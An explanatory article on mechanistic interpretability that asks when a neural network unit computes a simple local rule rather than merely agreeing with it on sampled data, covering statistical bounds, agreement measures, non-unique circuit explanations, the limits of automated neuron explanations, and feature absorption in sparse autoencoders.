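# When a neural network unit matches a simple local rule without computing it

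## Units, input windows and the two kinds of agreement

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. These steps depend on numbers called weights, which a training algorithm gradually adjusts until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. No programmer decides what each part of the network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by finding the algorithms that a trained network runs.

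Much of the field's evidence comes from researchers noticing that one small part of a network switches on when some condition holds in a small piece of the input (there is a curved edge here, the current word is "title"). They then adopt the condition as a description of that part. The description can fit nearly all the data and still be wrong about how the part works. Training may have stored a list of cases, or the part may follow the condition except on a handful of inputs, or it may respond to something else that tends to occur with the condition. Which of these is true matters on inputs outside the data where the description fits, and to anyone who wants to edit the network or vouch for it.

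### Units, weights and windows

A *unit* is a single number that a network computes for each input. Its value on a particular input is its *activation*. The usual case is a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and (in many networks) replaces a negative total with zero. Activity in an earlier unit raises the neuron's total if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any scalar function of the network's inputs. This wider definition is convenient because it also covers a channel of an image network (the same neuron repeated at every position in the image) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

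*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. These curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through 5-by-5 grids of weights. When an earlier and a later detector share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid between them trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit in effect adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Its *input window* is the patch of the image that can reach it through such connections, and pixels outside that patch have no effect on its activation.

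In a language model, the input window is the last few tokens (words or fragments of words) up to the current position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neuron activations in OPT, a family of publicly available language models. They found a neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model that fires on "title", "titles" and "Title" and almost nothing else. A one-token window is enough for this neuron, but that is an empirical finding. A neuron in a language model can in principle depend on every earlier token, so choosing a short window is already part of the hypothesis.

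A *local rule* is a short, explicit function of the input window, proposed as a description of what the unit computes. One example is "the current token is a form of *title*". Some rules allow other words between the tokens they match. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives the example of "Vancouver", then any other words, then "speaks", which together point to "English".

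### Behavioural and mechanistic agreement

Write u(w) for the unit's output on a window w, and r(w) for the rule's output. Activations come in degrees and most rules only answer yes or no, so someone has to pick a cut-off; Voita and colleagues count any non-zero activation as firing. *Behavioural agreement* is then a probability:

Pr[u(w) = r(w)], with w drawn from a stated distribution D.

The distribution is part of the definition because changing it can change how well a rule agrees with a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires on pets. The rule "dog" agrees with the unit on five of the six. If the cat is removed, the rule agrees on all the remaining images, even though the unit hasn't changed.

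Even a claim that a unit fires "if and only if" a rule holds tends to mean only that the two agree at a high rate. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector only if, on a collection of over 5 million tokens, it fired at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing.

*Mechanistic agreement* means that the computation producing the unit's output uses the rule's variables in the way the rule does. If so, the unit and the rule should agree on every possible window, including those that never appear in the data. If an experimenter changes one of the rule's variables inside the network and leaves the others alone, the output should change as the rule specifies. Disturbing anything that isn't part of the rule should leave the output unchanged.

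Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a way to measure agreement under interference. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy one internal quantity from the source run into the base run. In their example, the input is four shapes, and the answer is True if the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then whether the two results are the same. If the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair is equal, so the answer is False. The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair is unequal. If the network computes whether the first pair is equal, copying that result into the base run should change the answer to True, because both pairs now count as unequal. In a network whose weights they set by hand to implement the algorithm, every such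 swap gives the output the algorithm predicts.

A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the correct output. Geiger and colleagues note that when base and source are the same input, it reduces to ordinary input–output accuracy. Behavioural agreement is therefore the case where the experimenter swaps nothing. LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs near a given input, checks only behavioural agreement, so it gives the same explanation for two models that behave alike but differ inside.

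Trained networks do differ in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used swaps to find the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer, requiring success in more than 90% of swaps. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Accuracy could not have revealed this difference, though it is a fairly mild one, since circuits of different sizes might still run the same algorithm.

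### Four units and a thousand windows

In a toy example, a window is three letters, each from a to j, which gives 1,000 possible windows. The rule is "the first letter equals the third", and the 100 windows that satisfy it are positive. The training set contains 20 positive windows, all with a or b in the middle, such as *dad* and *gag*, and 180 negative windows, all with a middle letter from c to j, such as *bed* and *fig*. It contains no positives like *did* and no negatives like *bad*.

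This might produce a comparator unit, which compares the two end letters. It might instead produce a table unit, which stores the 20 positive windows from training and fires only on those. Storing separate responses for particular windows, instead of computing the rule that covers them, is called *lookup*.

A third possibility is a comparator with two *memorised exceptions*. It follows the rule except on the windows *gag*, where it has learned not to fire, and *bed*, where it has learned to fire. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind observes that English plurals have this structure, because adding "s" works most of the time but a model has to memorise the plural of "child".

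Finally, a unit could fire whenever the middle letter is a or b and ignore the ends entirely. It responds to a *correlated feature*, a different property of the input that coincides with the rule on the training data. Olah and colleagues raise the same worry about image networks, where a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different things. (A unit may also be polysemantic, responding to two or more unrelated properties, which complicates all of these cases.)

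The counts below show how many windows of each kind the four units get right.

| Unit | Equal ends, middle a or b (20, all in training) | Equal ends, middle c to j (80, none in training) | Unequal ends, middle a or b (180, none in training) | Unequal ends, middle c to j (720, of which 180 in training) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 20 | 80 | 180 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Table of 20 positives | 20 | 0 | 180 | 720 | 920 |
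| Comparator with two exceptions | 19 | 80 | 180 | 719 | 998 |
| Middle-letter detector | 20 | 0 | 0 | 720 | 740 |

The comparator, the table and the middle-letter detector agree with the rule on all 200 training windows. The comparator with exceptions agrees on 198, so it would rank last by training agreement, although over all 1,000 windows it agrees with the rule more often than any of the others except the true comparator. If its two misses, *gag* and *bed*, together make up one in 10,000 of the windows the network is trained on, its agreement on that distribution is 99.99%, and the misses may go unnoticed.

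The totals in the last column also make some units seem to match the rule better than they do. The rule is false on most windows, so a unit that never fires would agree with it on 900 of them. The table's total of 920 therefore means the unit correctly detected only 20 of the 100 windows where the rule is true.

Changing one letter of a training positive can produce an informative window. For example, changing the middle letter of *dad* can give *did*. The rule still holds and the comparator still fires, but the table has no entry for *did* and the middle-letter detector has no a or b to respond to, so neither fires. The same is true of all 80 positives missing from training. These windows show that the table and the middle-letter detector don't compute the rule, but they can't be used to distinguish the two from each other.

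To separate them, change an end letter instead, from *dad* to *bad*. Now the table is silent, as the rule requires, while the middle-letter detector fires. There are 180 windows like this, with unequal ends and a or b in the middle; the table is right on every one and the middle-letter detector is wrong on every one. (Their weights would give them away too, since the middle-letter detector has none on the end letters.)

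Neither test covers the exceptions, because both use only windows from outside the training set, and *gag* and *bed* are inside it. A researcher who ran all 260 new windows would find no difference between the comparator and the comparator with exceptions.

A more realistic table fails on new inputs much as the toy one does. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a memoriser built for addition modulo 113 (add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113). It stores the answers for 3,830 pairs and outputs zero for every other pair. In one split of the data, it gets 79 of the 8,939 unstored pairs right, or about 0.9%, which is what guessing would achieve.

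However, an analysis can mistake a table for a comparator if it averages activations over inputs that its hypothesised rule treats as the same, because the averaging then supplies the rule. Averaging the memoriser's outputs over all pairs with the same sum raises its accuracy on the unseen pairs to 100%, because every sum has at least one stored pair that contributes the answer. The toy table would pass in the same way, since its output averaged over the ten possible middle letters is 0.2 when the ends are equal and 0 when they aren't.

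### When a table is a legitimate implementation

The team at Google DeepMind points out that one can write out any neuron as a table over a finite set of inputs, with entries such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, so the existence of a table means little. The interesting claim is that the unit stores separate responses where a rule would have covered them. Some tasks have no such rule, so tables aren't suspect in themselves. Knowing one basketball player's team is little help with the next player, and a network that gets these facts right must have stored them.

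Rules about a single token, such as "is a digit", are close to this extreme. Tokens enter a language model as arbitrary index numbers, and the model first fetches a stored vector for each index. Nothing about the index for "7" makes it a digit, so the network has to store that fact token by token. The same is true of the "title" neuron. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 token detectors in the same 66-billion-parameter model, each for a small group of tokens that are mostly variants of one word. It is hard to see what such a unit could compute other than membership of a list. If every token on the list occurs in training, the rule and the table make the same predictions anyway.

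The letter-matching rule is a less clear-cut case. Letters are arbitrary symbols too, so the comparator may well be a table of ten small detectors, one for a at both ends, one for b at both ends, and so on. But the table's entries are pairs of end letters, which are exactly the variables in the rule, and the unit handles *did* as well as it handles *dad*. A table of all 100 positive windows would also agree with the rule on all 1,000 windows, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two tables, but each entry in the larger one includes a middle letter, which the rule does not use. Blanking out the signal from the middle letter inside the network does distinguish them. The ten-entry unit still fires on *dad*, while the hundred-entry unit does not, because it needs all three letters to match an entry.

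## What agreement on a sample of inputs can prove

A researcher can rarely run a unit on every possible window, so the usual test is to draw some windows at random and count how often the unit and the rule disagree. The count is often zero, but how much disagreement that rules out depends on the size of the sample.

### Zero disagreements in n windows

Let p be the true disagreement rate, meaning the probability that the unit and the rule differ on a window from the distribution D. If the researcher draws n windows independently, the probability that the unit and the rule agree on all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

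(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 windows without a disagreement, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero, for series of more than 30 patients.

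Memorised exceptions can be much rarer than 0.1%. Suppose a unit departs from its rule on a single window that turns up once in a million draws. A sample of 100,000 windows misses it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, which is about e^−0.1, or 90%. The researcher needs about three million windows for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the toy example, the comparator with two exceptions breaks its rule on one window in 10,000, so it would pass a test on 3,000 windows about 74% of the time.

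The formula assumes independent draws. Neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic and a style, so 3,000 consecutive tokens from one article provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the researcher chose the rule before looking at the sample. A researcher who tries 1,000 rules is more likely to find one that matches the whole sample by chance. Solving 1,000 × e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives a limit of about 9.9/n, so with 3,000 windows the disagreement rate could be as high as 0.33%. If the chosen rule also has no disagreements on a fresh sample of n windows, the limit returns to 3/n.

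Agreement on a sample also proves less when the unit rarely fires. If a unit fires on 1% of inputs, 3,000 windows contain about 30 firings. Even if the rule predicts all 30, that only shows that it misses no more than about 10% of the unit's firings.

### Measures for units that rarely fire

Accuracy, the share of windows on which unit and rule agree, has the same problem when a unit rarely fires. If a unit fires on 1% of windows, the rule "never fires" is 99% accurate. In the invented example below, the unit fires on 100 of 10,000 windows and the rule is true on 200.

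| | Rule true | Rule false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unit silent | 110 | 9,790 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The rule's accuracy is (90 + 9,790)/10,000, or 98.8%. That is worse than "never fires", although the rule covers most of the unit's firings and "never fires" covers none. Other measures give a more useful picture if we treat the rule as a prediction of the unit:

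- *Precision* is the share of rule-true windows on which the unit fires: 90/200, or 45%.
- *Recall* is the share of the unit's firings that the rule covers: 90/100, or 90%.
- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.60 here. It is high only when both are high.
- *Correlation* is 1 when unit and rule always match and 0 when neither carries any linear information about the other. For a two-by-two table it equals the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here that comes to 0.63.

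The rule "never fires" has a recall of zero, and its F1 counts as zero too. Correlation also works on graded activations, so it doesn't require a cut-off for firing.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by damaging good descriptions. The Missing Labels Test makes a description too narrow by deleting a random half of its positive labels, and the Extra Labels Test makes it too broad by adding random positive labels until there are twice as many. A measure should score the damaged description lower, and it passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units in both tests. They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their descriptions exactly.

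Five measures passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity (roughly, correlation without subtracting the averages), intersection over union (windows where both are on, divided by windows where either is) and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs. Accuracy failed both. Deleting half the labels lowered accuracy for only 24% of the real units, and doubling the labels lowered it for 70%.

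Precision failed the Missing Labels Test because the remaining labels are still correct. Recall failed the Extra Labels Test on every unit because any firing the description already covers stays covered when positive labels are added. Recall's failure matters because a common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask if the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. "Animal" would get a perfect score as a description of a unit that fires only on pets.

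Most of the failures happen because the unit rarely fires. With a perfect rule for a unit that fires on 1% of inputs, deleting half the positives lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.5%. If the unit fires on one input in 10,000, accuracy drops by only 0.005 percentage points, far below the threshold. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases. For units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall could detect the extra labels. The choice of sample also matters. Correlation failed the Extra Labels Test when half the sample consisted of the unit's strongest activations.

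Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They tested how reliably each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.72 for accuracy and 0.67 for recall.

The two tests are presented as necessary conditions for a reliable measure, but a measure that passes both can still miss memorised exceptions. The tests corrupt a description on a large scale, whereas an exception may affect only one window. If a rule is true on 100 windows in a sample and the unit fires on 99 of them and nowhere else, F1 is 0.995. To find the hundredth window, a researcher has to look at the individual disagreements between the rule and the unit.

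### Naming a neuron as learning in reverse

So far the sample has only tested a rule that came from elsewhere, but researchers often use the same sample to choose the rule, by scoring a long list of candidates and keeping the best. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this is roughly machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits fixed labels on a training set, while naming a neuron searches for a concept that fits a fixed neuron on a set of probing inputs. Either search can select a candidate that fits the sample by luck, so the theory that bounds the effect of such luck in machine learning also applies to naming neurons.

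Their main theorem assumes a finite list of candidate concepts and independent probing inputs. It then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every candidate's measured similarity to the neuron is within some distance r of its true similarity. For accuracy, with C candidates and n inputs,

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 2.3 percentage points. The winner's true accuracy is then at most 2r, or 4.6 points, below that of the best candidate on the list. The length of the list matters little because C appears inside a logarithm. With 20,000 candidates, r rises only to 2.6 points. The bound is much looser than 3/n because it has to hold for candidates with any level of agreement, including those that are wrong half the time.

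Measures that ignore the windows where unit and concept are both off converge more slowly, since fewer inputs count towards them. For intersection over union, the effective sample is only the inputs on which the neuron fires or the concept is present. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled fastest, even for a concept present in one input in a thousand. That is slightly awkward, as accuracy also failed both sanity checks. A modest sample can pin it down precisely and still leave the researcher knowing very little about a rare unit. (Yan and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the opposite way round from the table above, so their figures for the two don't line up with those of Oikarinen and colleagues.)

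They also offer a way to report several candidate concepts when the choice is unstable, which a single label would hide. The procedure draws many new datasets from the probing set, with replacement, and names the neuron again on each. It then collects the most frequent answers until they account for, say, 95 of 100 runs. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a naming method called Network Dissection, the top concept was chosen in 79% of runs on average, and about two concepts covered 90% of them. On another classifier, ConvNeXt-Base, the top concept was chosen in only 28% of runs, and it took about seven concepts to cover 90%.

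Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept. They assume that the right concept is on the candidate list and that its true similarity exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. The guarantee is stronger with a wider margin or more probing inputs. They also treat the runs as independent, which seems optimistic because all the resampled datasets come from the same probing set. If that set is unrepresentative, most of the runs will go wrong together.

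The guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions about the candidate list. Yan and colleagues motivate their paper with a chest X-ray model in which a neuron supposedly detects lung opacity but responds to markings specific to a hospital. Suppose the markings and the opacity coincide on every probing image. If both concepts are on the list, they tie, so there is no margin and the guarantee doesn't apply. If only opacity is on the list, the method can return it in every run, and the neuron's label will look very stable. More images from the same hospitals won't help in either case.

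### Windows from somewhere else

These guarantees apply to the distribution that supplied the sample. If a new distribution makes no window more than w times as common, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of w. A limit of 0.1% becomes 10% when w is 100. If the new distribution includes windows that the old one never produced, no finite w exists and the limit does not cover them. The table and the middle-letter detector in the toy example failed in this way.

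Matching the rule on a larger sample doesn't show that a unit computes it, because a complete lookup table would match the rule on every input without computing it. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough evidence of the available kind could single out its value. In interpretability, the question is whether the evidence can single out one account of what a network does.

### Many accounts of one small network

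In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two input bits is on. Apart from some added noise, it had only four possible inputs, so its behaviour was fully known.

They began by listing every circuit, meaning any part of the network that still computes XOR when run alone, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

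Their other search started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. They looked for neurons that carried the intermediate results, using the same kind of swap between two runs that Geiger and colleagues use. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, some for each algorithm. So even the swap test, which requires far more than matching outputs, did not single out one account.

Some of this multiplicity arises because certain combinations of neuron values never occur, as an example from a similar network shows. In one circuit, one first-layer neuron can be read as "not both bits on" and another as "both bits off". A neuron in the next layer takes these two as inputs and, with the same cut-off on its activation, fits two different gates: "the first input is off" and "both inputs are off". The gates differ only when the first input is off and the second is on, which would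 require the bits to be both on and both off. No input to the network can produce this, so we can't tell the gates apart from the network's behaviour. An experimenter could force the combination by copying one neuron's value from another run, and the two gates would then give different predictions.

Some of the other differences are slight. In the same network, two of the four formulas that passed the swap test can use the same pair of neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's value stands for a statement or its negation. Few people would call those rival theories of the network, so the raw counts probably overstate the real disagreement. However, the network also has placements that put the same step in different neurons.

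The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about large language models. They respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

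Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, because many incompatible explanations were about equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests that researchers should state which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. If several explanations then do equally well, they should report all of them. When at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only rule out rivals. Checking outputs on a sample covers one narrow kind of question, and intervening inside the network adds others.

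Méloux and colleagues allow that it may not matter that the account isn't unique if the goal is only to predict or control the network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general position that two theories are equivalent in practice if they agree about every prediction and intervention. It also warns that this position can become an excuse for vagueness, where researchers claim success on easy proxies and avoid the harder question of whether their explanations generalise. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to allow for harmless differences by comparing the whole families of circuits that could implement each interpretation. It treats two interpretations as equivalent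 if their families of circuits are equivalent.

The pragmatic reply seems right for predicting the XOR network. Every account gets all four inputs correct, so someone who picks the wrong account will still predict every output correctly. The reply is much less reassuring for a unit in a language model, because the rival accounts have only had to agree on a sample of inputs and may make different predictions on the next new window. Even someone who cares only about prediction then needs to know which account is right.

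## Explanations checked against activations on natural data

Researchers often get their first idea of what a unit does by looking for something shared by the few sentences that activate it most in a large collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that what the sentences share can change completely from one collection to another.

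### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They recorded the 768 numbers that its final layer computes at a marker attached to each sentence and treated each number as a neuron, so the input window is the whole sentence. Their four text collections were 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, 203,736 entries from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

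The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a particular song means. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, someone was taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who looked only at Quora would have found a clear rule and had no reason to doubt it.

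To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

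Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But they often didn't carry over between collections, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%. There is no particular reason for training to make a random direction detect anything, so a clear pattern among the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron detects it.

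Bolukbasi and colleagues name three causes. One is that each collection covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from the 768 numbers, so the most extreme sentences in any direction will be different kinds of sentence in each collection. They may also not be equally extreme. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other.

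The second cause, which explains why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT gives similar numbers to sentences about similar things. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whatever the direction encodes. The third is that the annotators varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Some neurons track something consistent across collections, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in any one collection and 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would give 1.7% for a single collection and practically nothing for four.

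### Explanations written by GPT-4

Reading sentences by hand is also too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated the work by using GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a procedure for explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 pieces of text. GPT-4 receives the 20 that activate a neuron most, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Given only this explanation and a piece of text, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

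Because neurons fire rarely, Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random text. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most explanations scored much lower, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores fell sharply when the method was applied to larger models.

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation, and could do very poorly on text unlike the text used for scoring. The score can also be too high on ordinary text. EleutherAI, which builds open-source tools for this kind of work, notes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall, so it tends to give high scores to explanations that are too broad, such as "stop" for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

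### A retest of the confident explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues retested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, where the explanation predicts a firing that doesn't happen, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and had it put each one in a sentence. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

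Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the sentences that should have activated them according to the explanations. Average recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered half of the test sentences on which the neurons fired. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

Some of the false positives look like missing entries in a list. A neuron for "four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. One for "color-related words" fired in a sentence about violet and pink but not on "magenta", which GPT-2 receives as "mag" and "enta". These neurons might follow the rule with exceptions, or they might store a list that the explanation overstates. The retest can't distinguish these possibilities, because both kinds of neuron would fail to fire on the same words.

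Huang and colleagues use an invented case to explain how a score above 0.8 is compatible with a precision of 0.64. The explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". The original score used ten pieces of text per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake can only show up if one of the random five contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the explanation has about a 99.5% chance of a perfect score. In the retest, half the words that fit the explanation would be "2001", so its precision would be 0.50. The two tests draw their text from different distributions. A user who only cares about average performance on ordinary text might reasonably prefer the original test, but the retest is much better at showing whether the neuron follows the stated rule.

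The recall figure probably understates the quality of the explanations a little, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that the best explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original scores and F1, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship can be hard to detect over such a narrow range.

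Many of the explanations are also vaguely worded. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't specify whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Someone has to decide which windows such a description covers before it can be a local rule, and the error rate depends on that decision. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

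Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal effect that the explanations suggest, using the swap between two runs described earlier. For example, if a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. For each concept, they swapped a growing share of the neurons, starting with those that the GPT-4 explanations tied to it most confidently. On most tasks this did no better than swapping random neurons. The explanations beat random choice only on numbers, and even there they did far worse than the simple method of picking neurons whose activations correlated with the concept on the test inputs.

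This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the explanations to edit a model. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular neuron computes its rule, because a neuron could compute the rule exactly and still have little effect if hundreds of others carry the same information. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

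Difficult negative examples make a test of a description more demanding. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test for sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, it uses up to 50 excerpts on which the feature fires, ranging from weak to strong activations, and 50 random excerpts on which it doesn't fire. It also includes up to 50 excerpts on which the feature doesn't fire but a similar one does. If a feature fires on weekdays but is described as firing on "dates", random text might never reveal the mistake, but excerpts that activate a feature for months probably would. One language model writes the descriptions, and a different one uses them to predict when the features fire on articles that weren't used to write the descriptions.

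People can predict when a feature will fire if its description is good. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used written descriptions to predict whether sparse-autoencoder features in a medical search model would fire on particular passages. Their averaged predictions were right on 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were firings they hadn't expected. There were no false positives, but the feature didn't fire on only 15 of the passages, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%. The features also came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical features.

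In image models, even fairly flexible descriptions cover only a small part of what neurons do. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) searched for the formula that best described each of 512 neurons in a scene classifier. Each formula combined up to three concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog". They split each neuron's activations into five ranges and measured the overlap between the active pixels and the formula's pixels as intersection over union. With human labels, the average was 0.22 for the weakest activations and 0.07 for the strongest. Stretching coarse activation maps to the size of the image may cause some of the mismatch, but the best formulas also contained only about a fifth of the area where the neurons were most active, which seems too little for blurred edges to explain.

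### A feature that goes silent on "short"

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have also applied GPT-4-style explanations to sparse autoencoders, including ones trained on Anthropic's model Claude. They hope that an autoencoder's features will be easier to describe than neurons. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that these features can also unexpectedly fail to activate on some inputs that fit their descriptions.

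Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using published autoencoders for its layers. One feature appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where another feature that responds to variants of that word fires instead. They call this *feature absorption*, because the more specific feature has absorbed the role of the general one.

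This happens because of how an autoencoder is trained. Its encoder turns the model's activations into feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction per active feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises feature activity. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder that represents the word and the property separately has to activate two features whenever "short" occurs. The penalty is lower if the "short" feature's decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" feature stays off for that word.

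Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length one. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. The general feature subtracts δ times the b component from its activation, and the specific feature's decoder direction becomes b + δa. On the word "short", the model's activation is a + b, the general feature fires at 1 − δ and the specific one fires at 1. The decoder produces

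(1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b,

which is exactly right for every δ. If "short" makes up a share p of inputs and other S-words a share q, the average total activity is

p(2 − δ) + q.

The total falls as δ rises (from 0.30 to 0.25 when p = 0.05 and q = 0.20), so the penalty pushes δ towards 1, where the general feature does not fire on "short". The proof sets no limit on the length of decoder directions, but autoencoders often do. If every direction must have length one, the specific feature has to fire at about 1.41 to rebuild a + b alone, which is still less than the total of 2 that separate features would need.

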